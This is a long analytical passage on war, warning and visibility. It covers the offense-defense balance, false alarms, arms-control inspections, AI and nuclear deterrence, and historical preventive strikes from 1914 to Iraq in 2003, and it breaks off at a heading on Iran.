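When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a state can wait until a rival begins to acquire offensive weapons, which gives it earlier warning. AI probably doesn't allow this, since the same data centre can design defences or plan cyberattacks. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, and critics question whether that distinction means much for any technology.

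Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and he finds support in European, American and ancient Chinese history. In a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon calls an earlier version of Van Evera's test "back-of-the-envelope" and thinks the idea deserves a more systematic test. The statistical tests in *Offense-defense theory* cast doubt on whether shifts in the offense-defense balance affect the likelihood of war or smaller military disputes.

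Another objection comes from Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace*, which examines railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and disputes the usual view that some of these favoured attack and others defence. Tanks spearheaded Germany's breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve might have used tanks to cut it off.

Critics also say that nobody can measure the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, respond by defining it as what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on its own forces. Even with an agreed measure, states might not fare steadily worse as attack gets easier. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, they fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large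 armies to deter each other and the wars they fight are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller and shorter.

### How the balance changes with scale

Glaser and Kaufmann tie their ratio to what the defender has already spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens to the balance when both sides spend more. In one of their models, a defender's software contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and repairs D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. On average that leaves

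A(N − D)/N

When an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the same flaws, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can use 1.6 on average, because the defender will sometimes have found the same ones. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

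The same pattern appears in a model of invasion. The front has ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and a defender can hold off twice its own number. If each army has two units, the defender must spread its troops across the front, with 0.2 units at each place. The attacker sends one unit to each of two places, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each army has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at each place, so no attackers get through.

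When both sides' forces grow, defenders benefit only if they can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this with interceptor missiles, because the interceptors would start to get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile that would otherwise hit, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. They leave the question open for drone swarms, because defending drones could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

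AI lets both sides deploy more, whether drones or searches for software flaws. It may therefore favour attackers in some field for a few years and then favour defenders. In software, this reversal would come sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to say how this affects the risk of war, because the link between war and the balance between attack and defence is disputed.

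### Alarms that are usually wrong

If short warning is dangerous, faster alarms look like an obvious remedy. But attacks are so rare that even a good detector will mostly be wrong when it sounds. Take one that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days, and suppose that the true chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would detect about one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

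(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. A government that launched its missiles on every alarm would start a war by mistake about once every three years.

If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a real attack when both sound an alarm is about 91 percent. An alarm is therefore much more useful to a government that has time for another check.

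On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, NORAD, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Screens at the Pentagon showed the same attack, but they drew on the same computers and so could not confirm it. Officers checked the original radar and satellite data, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so the officers had time to check.

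If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 in a crisis, a single alarm from the same detector is right about 91 percent of the time. Leaders then have good reason to trust it more. But if each side trusts its alarms more because it has seen the other go on alert, they are in Schelling's spiral.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists shrinking decision times among the main ways AI could make escalation harder to stop. No Cold War proxy war became a war between the great powers, and the paper attributes this partly to leaders having hours to decide. A government that learns of an attack ten minutes sooner can use those minutes to check the warning, unless it also programs its forces to respond ten minutes sooner.

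A side whose forces can survive an attack is under less pressure to respond before the facts are clear. Schelling estimates that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10 percent chance of surviving. With the 2,000, a side that waits to find out whether an alarm is real risks losing nine tenths of its bombers, a risk it avoids with the 200.

### Warnings that leaders had and did not use

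A government can also receive a true warning and fail to use it. Roberta Wohlstetter studied the most famous example in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). By late 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and on 27 November Washington sent the Pacific Fleet what it called a war warning. But the dispatch pointed to Southeast Asia. In Hawaii the army prepared for sabotage and parked its aircraft close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of 7 December a radar station picked up the Japanese planes about 50 minutes before the attack, but the officer who took the station's call assumed they were American bombers due from California. Wohlstetter concluded that the useful signals were buried among many misleading ones and stood out only in hindsight.

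In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Richard Betts compared Pearl Harbor with other cases, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. The victims had usually had some warning. Betts put more of the blame on political leaders, who did not believe the warnings or delayed acting on them because mobilising was expensive and might provoke the enemy. This evidence comes mostly from attacks that achieved surprise. Cases in which a defender heeded a warning and the attacker gave up are much harder to find, so the record may make warning look less useful than it is.

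Israel's experience in 1973 shows how an earlier alarm can weaken a later one. That spring, Israel saw signs of an Egyptian attack and raised its readiness at considerable expense, but no war followed. When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely because it believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to counter Israel's air force. Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours of warning, enough to call up the reserves. In the early hours of 6 October, a well-placed source reported that the attack would come that day, and it began about ten hours later.

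Those ten hours also gave Israel a chance to strike first. The chief of staff proposed an air attack, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it attacked first. As Fearon found for 1914, striking first had political drawbacks that weighed against its military advantage.

The warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was unusually early and public. American intelligence had concluded months beforehand that Russia was planning a large attack. The United States and Britain published much of what they knew, and anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures. French intelligence saw the troops too, but thought an invasion would harm Russia too much to be likely. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, urged people not to panic and ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. Shortly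 before the first strikes, Ukrainian forces moved some of their aircraft and air defences, and many of these survived. American officials were right that Russia would attack, but Kyiv did not fall within days as they had feared.

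## Can being seen make conflict more likely?

In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect visibility prevents war because A won't pay for a programme that B is certain to find. B can learn only whether A is arming in that model. Real inspectors and satellites reveal more, such as where A keeps its missiles, how well it guards them and which of them don't work. A knows that B could use that information in an attack.

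### Why a deal can fail when both sides want it

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) begins with a puzzle like Fearon's. Arms are expensive, so two rivals, A and B, should prefer a deal that gives each what it would have gained by arming and saves the money. A can choose how much to let B see, and with enough inspectors B would catch any cheating at once. So the usual explanation for the lack of such deals, that states fear secret cheating, also needs a reason why A would keep inspectors out.

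Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B is likely enough to detect cheating that A doesn't try it. The security requirement is that what B learns doesn't help it so much in a war or an arms race that B would rather attack than keep the deal.

Powell's example, with a few changes, illustrates this. As before, the total is worth 10, each state can expect 4 from a war, and the next round counts for 0.9 as much as this one. A can spend 0.2 a round trying to build a weapon, with a 60 percent chance of success each time. Once armed, A could expect 7.2 from a war. Without a deal, B attacks before A can finish.

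A deal can offer A at most 2 on top of its 4, because 2 is what a war would waste. A loses this reward if B detects the programme or if A finishes the weapon and reveals it. If τ is the chance that B detects an unfinished programme in a given round, A keeps the deal as long as

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4τ) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.6 × (7.2 − 4) − 0.2

The left side is what A can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The condition holds if τ is at least 62 percent. If B's own satellites and spies can meet that threshold, the deal needs no inspectors, but otherwise A has to admit some.

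Suppose the inspectors' reports also improve B's odds in a war. Everything after the current round is worth 9 today. A must get at least 5.13 of that, because it could expect that much by expelling the inspectors and building the weapon. B must get at least what it could expect from attacking with the inspectors' information.

| B's chance of winning, given what inspectors report | Detection rate the deal needs | Least that A and B together will accept, out of 9 | Is a deal possible? |
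|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 8.73 | Yes |
| 52.5% | 77% | 8.91 | Yes |
| 55% | 92% | 9.09 | No |

If inspections give B a gain of five percentage points, no deal is possible, even if the inspectors would catch every violation. Such a small gain is enough because A's weapon is quick to build and very powerful. But if inspections revealed only whether A was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however fast A could arm. Hidden information therefore causes war here only if B also can't credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, which is the commitment problem with the roles reversed.

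### Inspectors in Iraq, Britain and the Soviet Union

Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, during the Cold War and involving Iraq after 1990. Together they account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein, who lived in palaces big enough to conceal such work. Iraq obstructed visits almost only at sites like these. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

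This conflicts with Saddam's statement to his interrogator that he had mainly feared Iran. Coe and Vaynman agree with the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that the evidence contradicts the Iran explanation. They also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, which is harder to establish. As Schram points out, fear of exposure explains why Saddam turned inspectors away, but not why he risked an invasion that his army was sure to lose.

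The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about how friends as well as enemies would react, since France might stop believing that Britain could defend it.

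How much secrecy a state must give up to allow verification depends partly on engineering. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits at its own plants. The two countries agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, after American officials designed a narrower scheme. It used a sensor at the gate of a missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles.

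### Why some technologies resist control

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. A rival needs closer inspections when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon will also see many other things.

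| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles to a deal. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would expose other secrets, but states can often do without them. Example: warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | A deal needs close inspections, which states can tolerate. Example: production of nuclear fuel | The "dead zone", where deals almost always fail. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

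Vaynman and Volpe find one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

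As Vaynman and Volpe describe it in the RAND collection, AI has the features of the dead zone. But their list of 24 technologies leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not show whether a limit on AI chips would be equally hard to agree on.

Vaynman's two papers differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed to limits in the 1972 SALT I accords. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but Volpe and Vaynman point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962. The Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and warheads, which made the two programmes hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s they kept their missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre. If Volpe and Vaynman are right, better satellite images help states agree on limits only when military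 and civilian sites look different.

### Secrets that stop working once revealed

A state may also want to show a rival how strong it is but be unable to do so without weakening itself. In 1904, Japan could not prove its strength without giving away its war plan. Similarly, if B can secretly disable A's missiles, revealing the method would let A fix the weakness. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets keep it secret. They could have announced it without making it less effective, unlike B's method of disabling the missiles.

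Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace that capability with something similar, and if the rival seems unlikely to find a countermeasure. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change their procedures. But the United States kept quiet about a reported programme to jam Soviet command networks, which the Soviets could have countered fairly cheaply.

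A state can sometimes reveal a capability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks governments can often do this. Holmes adds that crews who never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

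Even a convincing demonstration can backfire. If B is publicly known to be able to carry out limited strikes, this can embolden A. In Schram's model, it can also make B's response predictable, so A can build as much as possible without provoking a war.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, and within about a year the photographs had largely disproved the belief. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) puts the totals for 1961 at 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

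The photographs removed a reason to race, though the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 long-range missiles. They also showed where the Soviet missiles were. The missiles stood above ground at a few sites, and their crews needed hours to prepare them for launch. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, an aide to President Kennedy, circulated a study of a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Such an attack was plausible only because there were few targets and American planners now knew where to find them. Some of Kaysen's colleagues were appalled, and Kennedy never adopted the plan.

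That October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the strength of the American arsenal, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his own. Historians count the weakness of the Soviet arsenal among his reasons for secretly sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government. The satellites corrected a dangerous American mistake, but they probably also contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

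By the time of SALT I, American satellites could count Soviet silos, but American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of them. The Soviets also had missiles on submarines. Satellite photographs of silos therefore helped the United States check Soviet compliance but were of little use for a first strike.

### Can new sensors find hidden nuclear forces?

A nuclear state can protect its weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them or building many of them. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that this protection is weakening. By their estimate, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017. Better satellites, drones and ground sensors also make mobile missiles easier to find. Lieber and Press conclude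 that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy.

A first strike has to be almost perfect, however. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos and the warheads fail independently, about two silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. Submarines pose the same problem. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines would sink all ten only 60 percent of the time, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

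Researchers reach different conclusions about how much AI will help the attacker. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are hard to find today. After examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, Sanchez finds that only AI processing of sonar recordings offers a real improvement, and that this improvement is incremental. Both could be right, because a technology that adds little now could add far more after a decade of much faster research.

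In a late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would let an attacker reliably find all of an enemy's missile trucks and submarines. They think AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search for the trucks, because armies hold many images of these vehicles and more satellite data than analysts can read. But the defender can string netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Submarines are getting harder to hear because they are becoming quieter while background noise in the ocean rises. An attacker also can't rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, so a president would have to trust the AI system's conclusion that it had found them all.

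*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's nuclear forces as much more vulnerable than one would expect from their numbers, and takes recent attacks as a warning. In 2025 Israel destroyed many of Iran's missile launchers, and Ukraine hit Russian bombers at their bases. Those attacks were weak tests of concealment, though, because Israeli aircraft could fly over Iran almost freely and the Russian bombers were parked in the open.

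Defenders can also be slow to notice that they are exposed, as the Soviet Union was. According to Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far better than most analysts believed. After a spy ring told the Soviets about the tracking, they made their submarines quieter.

A's fear that its rival B has located its missiles can be dangerous even if B's sensors aren't good enough to find them. A may disperse the missiles in a crisis or prepare to launch them at the first alarm, and B could mistake either step for an attack. A public claim that AI has made submarines easy to find might have the same effect, even if it were false.

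### Knowing who is ahead

In a technology race, each side may also learn how close its rival is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model developers competing to build the first powerful AI. The danger in their model is an accident that harms everyone, not a war. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the winner is the one with the highest capability after subtracting its safety level. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

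Suppose there are two developers and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. Let η stand for enmity, which is close to 0 if losing to the rival is almost as good as winning, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The leader can be careful only to the extent that the other developer isn't tempted to overtake it by being reckless. Its level of safety is therefore

Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the two are tied, both choose a safety level of zero.

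If each developer knows only its own capability, a strong one expects to win, so it can be careful. When capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is about 8 percent if each developer knows only its own capability and 23 percent if each knows both. In the first case, disaster is possible only if both capabilities are below 2, which is true of 25 percent of pairs. In the second, it is possible whenever the lead is less than 1, which is true of 44 percent. If the developers don't know even their own capabilities, both choose full safety.

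Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state whose remaining capability is greater by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−md</sup>), where m measures how decisive a lead is. Two equally capable states that know they are equal, with enmity of 1, choose a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. When m is 10, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 88 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. When m is 2, a state with the same lead wins only 60 percent of the time, so both states choose the maximum safety level.

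Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when leads are highly decisive. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes riskier once m, which measures how decisive a lead is, rises above about 6. Below that level, small leads are not worth much risk, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with historical cases that fit only loosely. The United States sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. This shows that a visible rival can make a state hurry, but not that the United States took more risks with safety. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race, but most of its neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known.

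The models also leave out negotiation and attack, so a state that learns it is hopelessly behind can only accept defeat, which makes the race safer. In Fearon's theory, the same discovery can lead to a preventive war.

### What the rival learns

Suppose B's inspectors visit A's half-built data centre. They may find that A has installed no more chips than the two agreed, which makes war less likely if B had suspected A of installing more. They may also learn which building houses the cooling equipment, which makes an attack easier, although an attack would achieve less if A could continue the work elsewhere.

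If a government that feared A's success learns that A's project is failing, it can call off its plans to attack. A government like Baliga and Sjöström's opportunists may respond to the same news by deciding that it is time to attack.

They may also learn how far ahead A is. If A leads by a few weeks and a small lead is decisive, both sides have reason to neglect safety. If A leads by two years, B has less reason to neglect safety but more reason to consider bombing A's laboratories.

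## Have states fought over buildups they could see, or over those they could not?

States have gone to war over buildups they had watched for years, over some they discovered late, and in 2003 over one that did not exist. Counting these wars can't settle whether visibility prevents war. In the worked example from Debs and Monteiro's model, visibility does prevent war, but it also raises the share of wars that begin with a detected programme. That share is 17 percent when visibility is 20 percent, 53 percent when visibility is 50 percent, and 89 percent when visibility is 70 percent. Above 75 percent visibility there are no buildups or wars, so a count of wars would leave out these cases.

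It helps more to ask what each attacker knew, how much time it thought it had, and why it chose to fight or not.

| Case | What the attacker could see | How long it thought it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | A large army expansion and new railways | Two or three years | Risked war in a crisis and got one |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A reactor under international inspection, but not Iraq's plans for it | Weeks or months until the reactor started | Bombed it |
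| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Fuel leaving a reactor, but not how much plutonium North Korea already had | Some months | Prepared to strike, then made a deal |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Ambiguous signs of weapons work | Several years, or about one if Iraq bought nuclear material abroad | Invaded |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Photographs of a disguised reactor | Months at most | Bombed it |
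| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Known enrichment sites, but little of any work on a bomb | Months according to Israel; American agencies saw no decision to build one | Bombed the sites |

### An army growing in plain sight

Germany could see Russia's buildup unusually clearly. An army programme Russia adopted in 1914 would have added almost half a million men to its peacetime forces by 1917. New railways, built partly with French loans, would have carried them to the border faster. That threatened Germany's war plan, which relied on defeating France before Russia could mobilise.

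In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. Moltke expected Russia to be too strong in two or three years. Jagow, who later recorded the conversation, refused. But after the assassination at Sarajevo that summer, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia at the risk of war with Russia.

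In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that is certain to be seen arming does so only if its rival would tolerate it. Russia armed openly, but Germany did not tolerate it. Russia may have misjudged what Germany would accept, which is the kind of error Schram's model allows. Russia was also responding to Germany's 1913 army expansion and counting on French help, whereas Debs and Monteiro's basic model has no allies and lets only one state arm. Part of Russia's growing strength came from its population and industry, which its government could not have capped, and Powell's theory fits that part better.

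Historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 planned a preventive war or took a risk in the hope that the war would stay local. The case shows that war can break out even when a state has had years of warning and a good view of its rival's army. It is weaker evidence that Germany's view of Russia's army caused the war.

### Two reactors

Israel bombed a publicly known reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a secret one in Syria in 2007, both before they started operating.

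France had sold Iraq its Osirak reactor for peaceful research, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran as early as 1977. Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in 1980. Iranian aircraft then hit Osirak but did little damage, and Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981.

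Israel's government expected Iraq's reactor to start within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. So Israel's time to respond was running out well before Iraq could build a bomb. Inspections did not reassure Israel, because it did not trust what Iraq would do with the reactor later.

The raid may have made Iraq's next buildup harder to see. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme in earnest. Fuhrmann notes that when the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were.

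Syria tried to keep its nuclear reactor secret from the start. It began building the reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help, and hid its shape behind walls and a roof. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in early 2007 and bombed the site that September. Detection had taken about six years, which left Israel a few months to act before the reactor could start.

Israel first asked the United States to bomb the building. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because an attack without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. The two allies had much the same evidence and the same few months to act,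 but only Israel, which felt directly threatened, attacked.

Israel could expect both raids to succeed because each targeted the one facility that the rest of the programme depended on. The attack on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Neither raid set off a wider war, and Syria did not retaliate. Both attacks were likely to work and to cause few losses, so in Debs and Monteiro's model it took little to make them worthwhile.

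### Buildups that rivals saw and left alone

In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. The IAEA had found irregularities that suggested North Korea was hiding some of its plutonium. In May, North Korea began unloading the fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon while inspectors watched. The rods, about 8,000 in all, held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The fuel had to cool before North Korea could extract the plutonium, so the United States had some months to act.

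William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the American government had been ready to risk a war to stop the programme. American planners thought they could destroy the reactor. But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and the planners expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in its first three months. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments agreed to freeze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

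Fuhrmann lists other attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out:

- In the early 1960s American officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, or using small nuclear weapons, to stop China from getting the bomb.
- In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant.
- In the 1980s India approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation.

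In each case the would-be attacker knew about the programme in time to attack, but China, South Africa and Pakistan all went on to build nuclear weapons. These cases fit the part of the model in which the rival would lose more by attacking than by accepting the result, so it doesn't attack. A history that covered only the wars would suggest that states usually attack the nuclear programmes they can see.

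We know about these near misses because officials wrote memoirs and archives opened. A government that decided against a weapons programme because it expected its rivals to find out may have left no record. Such decisions would be the best evidence for Debs and Monteiro's claim that visibility keeps the peace.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro developed their theory largely to explain the American invasion of Iraq. While United Nations inspectors were out of Iraq, from December 1998 to November 2002, the United States depended on satellites, defectors and intercepted messages. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, or within about a year if it got the nuclear material from abroad. After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme, which makes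 it a mistaken war in this report's terms.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that rational leaders could have started the war. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam Hussein from any later attempt to remove him, and fighting him before he had one looked easy, because American forces had beaten his army with little difficulty in 1991. In their model, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the US government less confident that its intelligence agencies would find a threat in time. The attacks also made a nuclear Iraq look more dangerous, since Iraq might pass a weapon to terrorists.

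Inspections could not give the United States the proof it wanted that Iraq had no weapons programme, because finding nothing doesn't fully rule one out. The United States also wanted to be confident that it would catch any future attempt to start one, and it no longer was.

The comparison with North Korea supports Debs and Monteiro's reading. North Korea had a real weapons programme, but it could devastate Seoul, so attacking it would have risked far greater losses than invading Iraq. A nuclear weapon would also have changed less there, because the United States already had few good options against North Korea. Their theory therefore gives a reason why the United States invaded Iraq, which had no programme, but not North Korea, which did.

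In the worked example, attacking without an alarm made sense only if the chance of a hidden programme was above 56 percent. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty. Under the model, attacking on a 1 percent chance would make sense only if the loss from war were no more than a hundredth of the loss it prevented.

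The political scientist David Lake thinks this account leaves out what went wrong. His *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) had already argued that both governments deluded themselves and caused their own information failures. In a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the blog The Duck of Minerva, he asks where the uncertainty was. Nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, they thought they had seen the buildup, whereas in the model a state attacks on suspicion.

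Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. There was doubt inside the government, since the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the October 2002 estimate and saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But at least some leaders spoke as if they were certain. In August 2002, Cheney told an audience that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction.

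Lake asks why Saddam did so little to clear himself once an invasion was likely, and suggests that he wanted to keep Iran and Iraq's Shia majority guessing, though Coe and Vaynman doubt the part about Iran. Debs and Monteiro reply that war occurs in their model without any such motive, so the motive was not a necessary cause. They also think Saddam's strategy was risky but rational, because he hoped that France or Russia would stop the invasion, or that American casualties would turn the public against it.

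Saddam may have cooperated at the end. William Spaniel, then a doctoral student in political science, points out that Iraq opened up to inspectors in February 2003, after the arrival of 100,000 American troops in Kuwait had shown Saddam that the threat was real. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later wrote that inspections had been going well and that Iraqi officials had become almost frantic to supply material. Spaniel argues that if uncertainty had caused the war, the United States should have gone back to negotiating at that point.

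Debs and Monteiro discount Blix's memoir and note that his reports to the UN before the invasion were ambiguous. But Blix was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while Mohamed ElBaradei's IAEA teams looked for nuclear work. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro's argument depends mainly on nuclear weapons, so ElBaradei's report counts against it more than Blix's memoir does.

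Even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it might still have attacked because it doubted that it could catch a later one. This further defence of the theory is consistent with the longer model, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any inspection result would then be compatible with war.

Lake's strongest criticism is that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but largely ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director estimated that the war would cost 50 to 60 billion dollars. By 2011 Congress had provided about 800 billion. If leaders had expected costs more than ten times as high, an attack would have been justified only if a hidden programme were more than ten times as likely. Washington Monthly similarly asked how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could be too costly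 if occupying a country for most of a decade was not.

Debs and Monteiro can explain why attacking Iraq appealed to leaders who held those beliefs. Their model takes the beliefs as given, so it can't explain why the leaders expected to lose little in a war or gave so little weight to inspectors' reports.

### Iran since 2025

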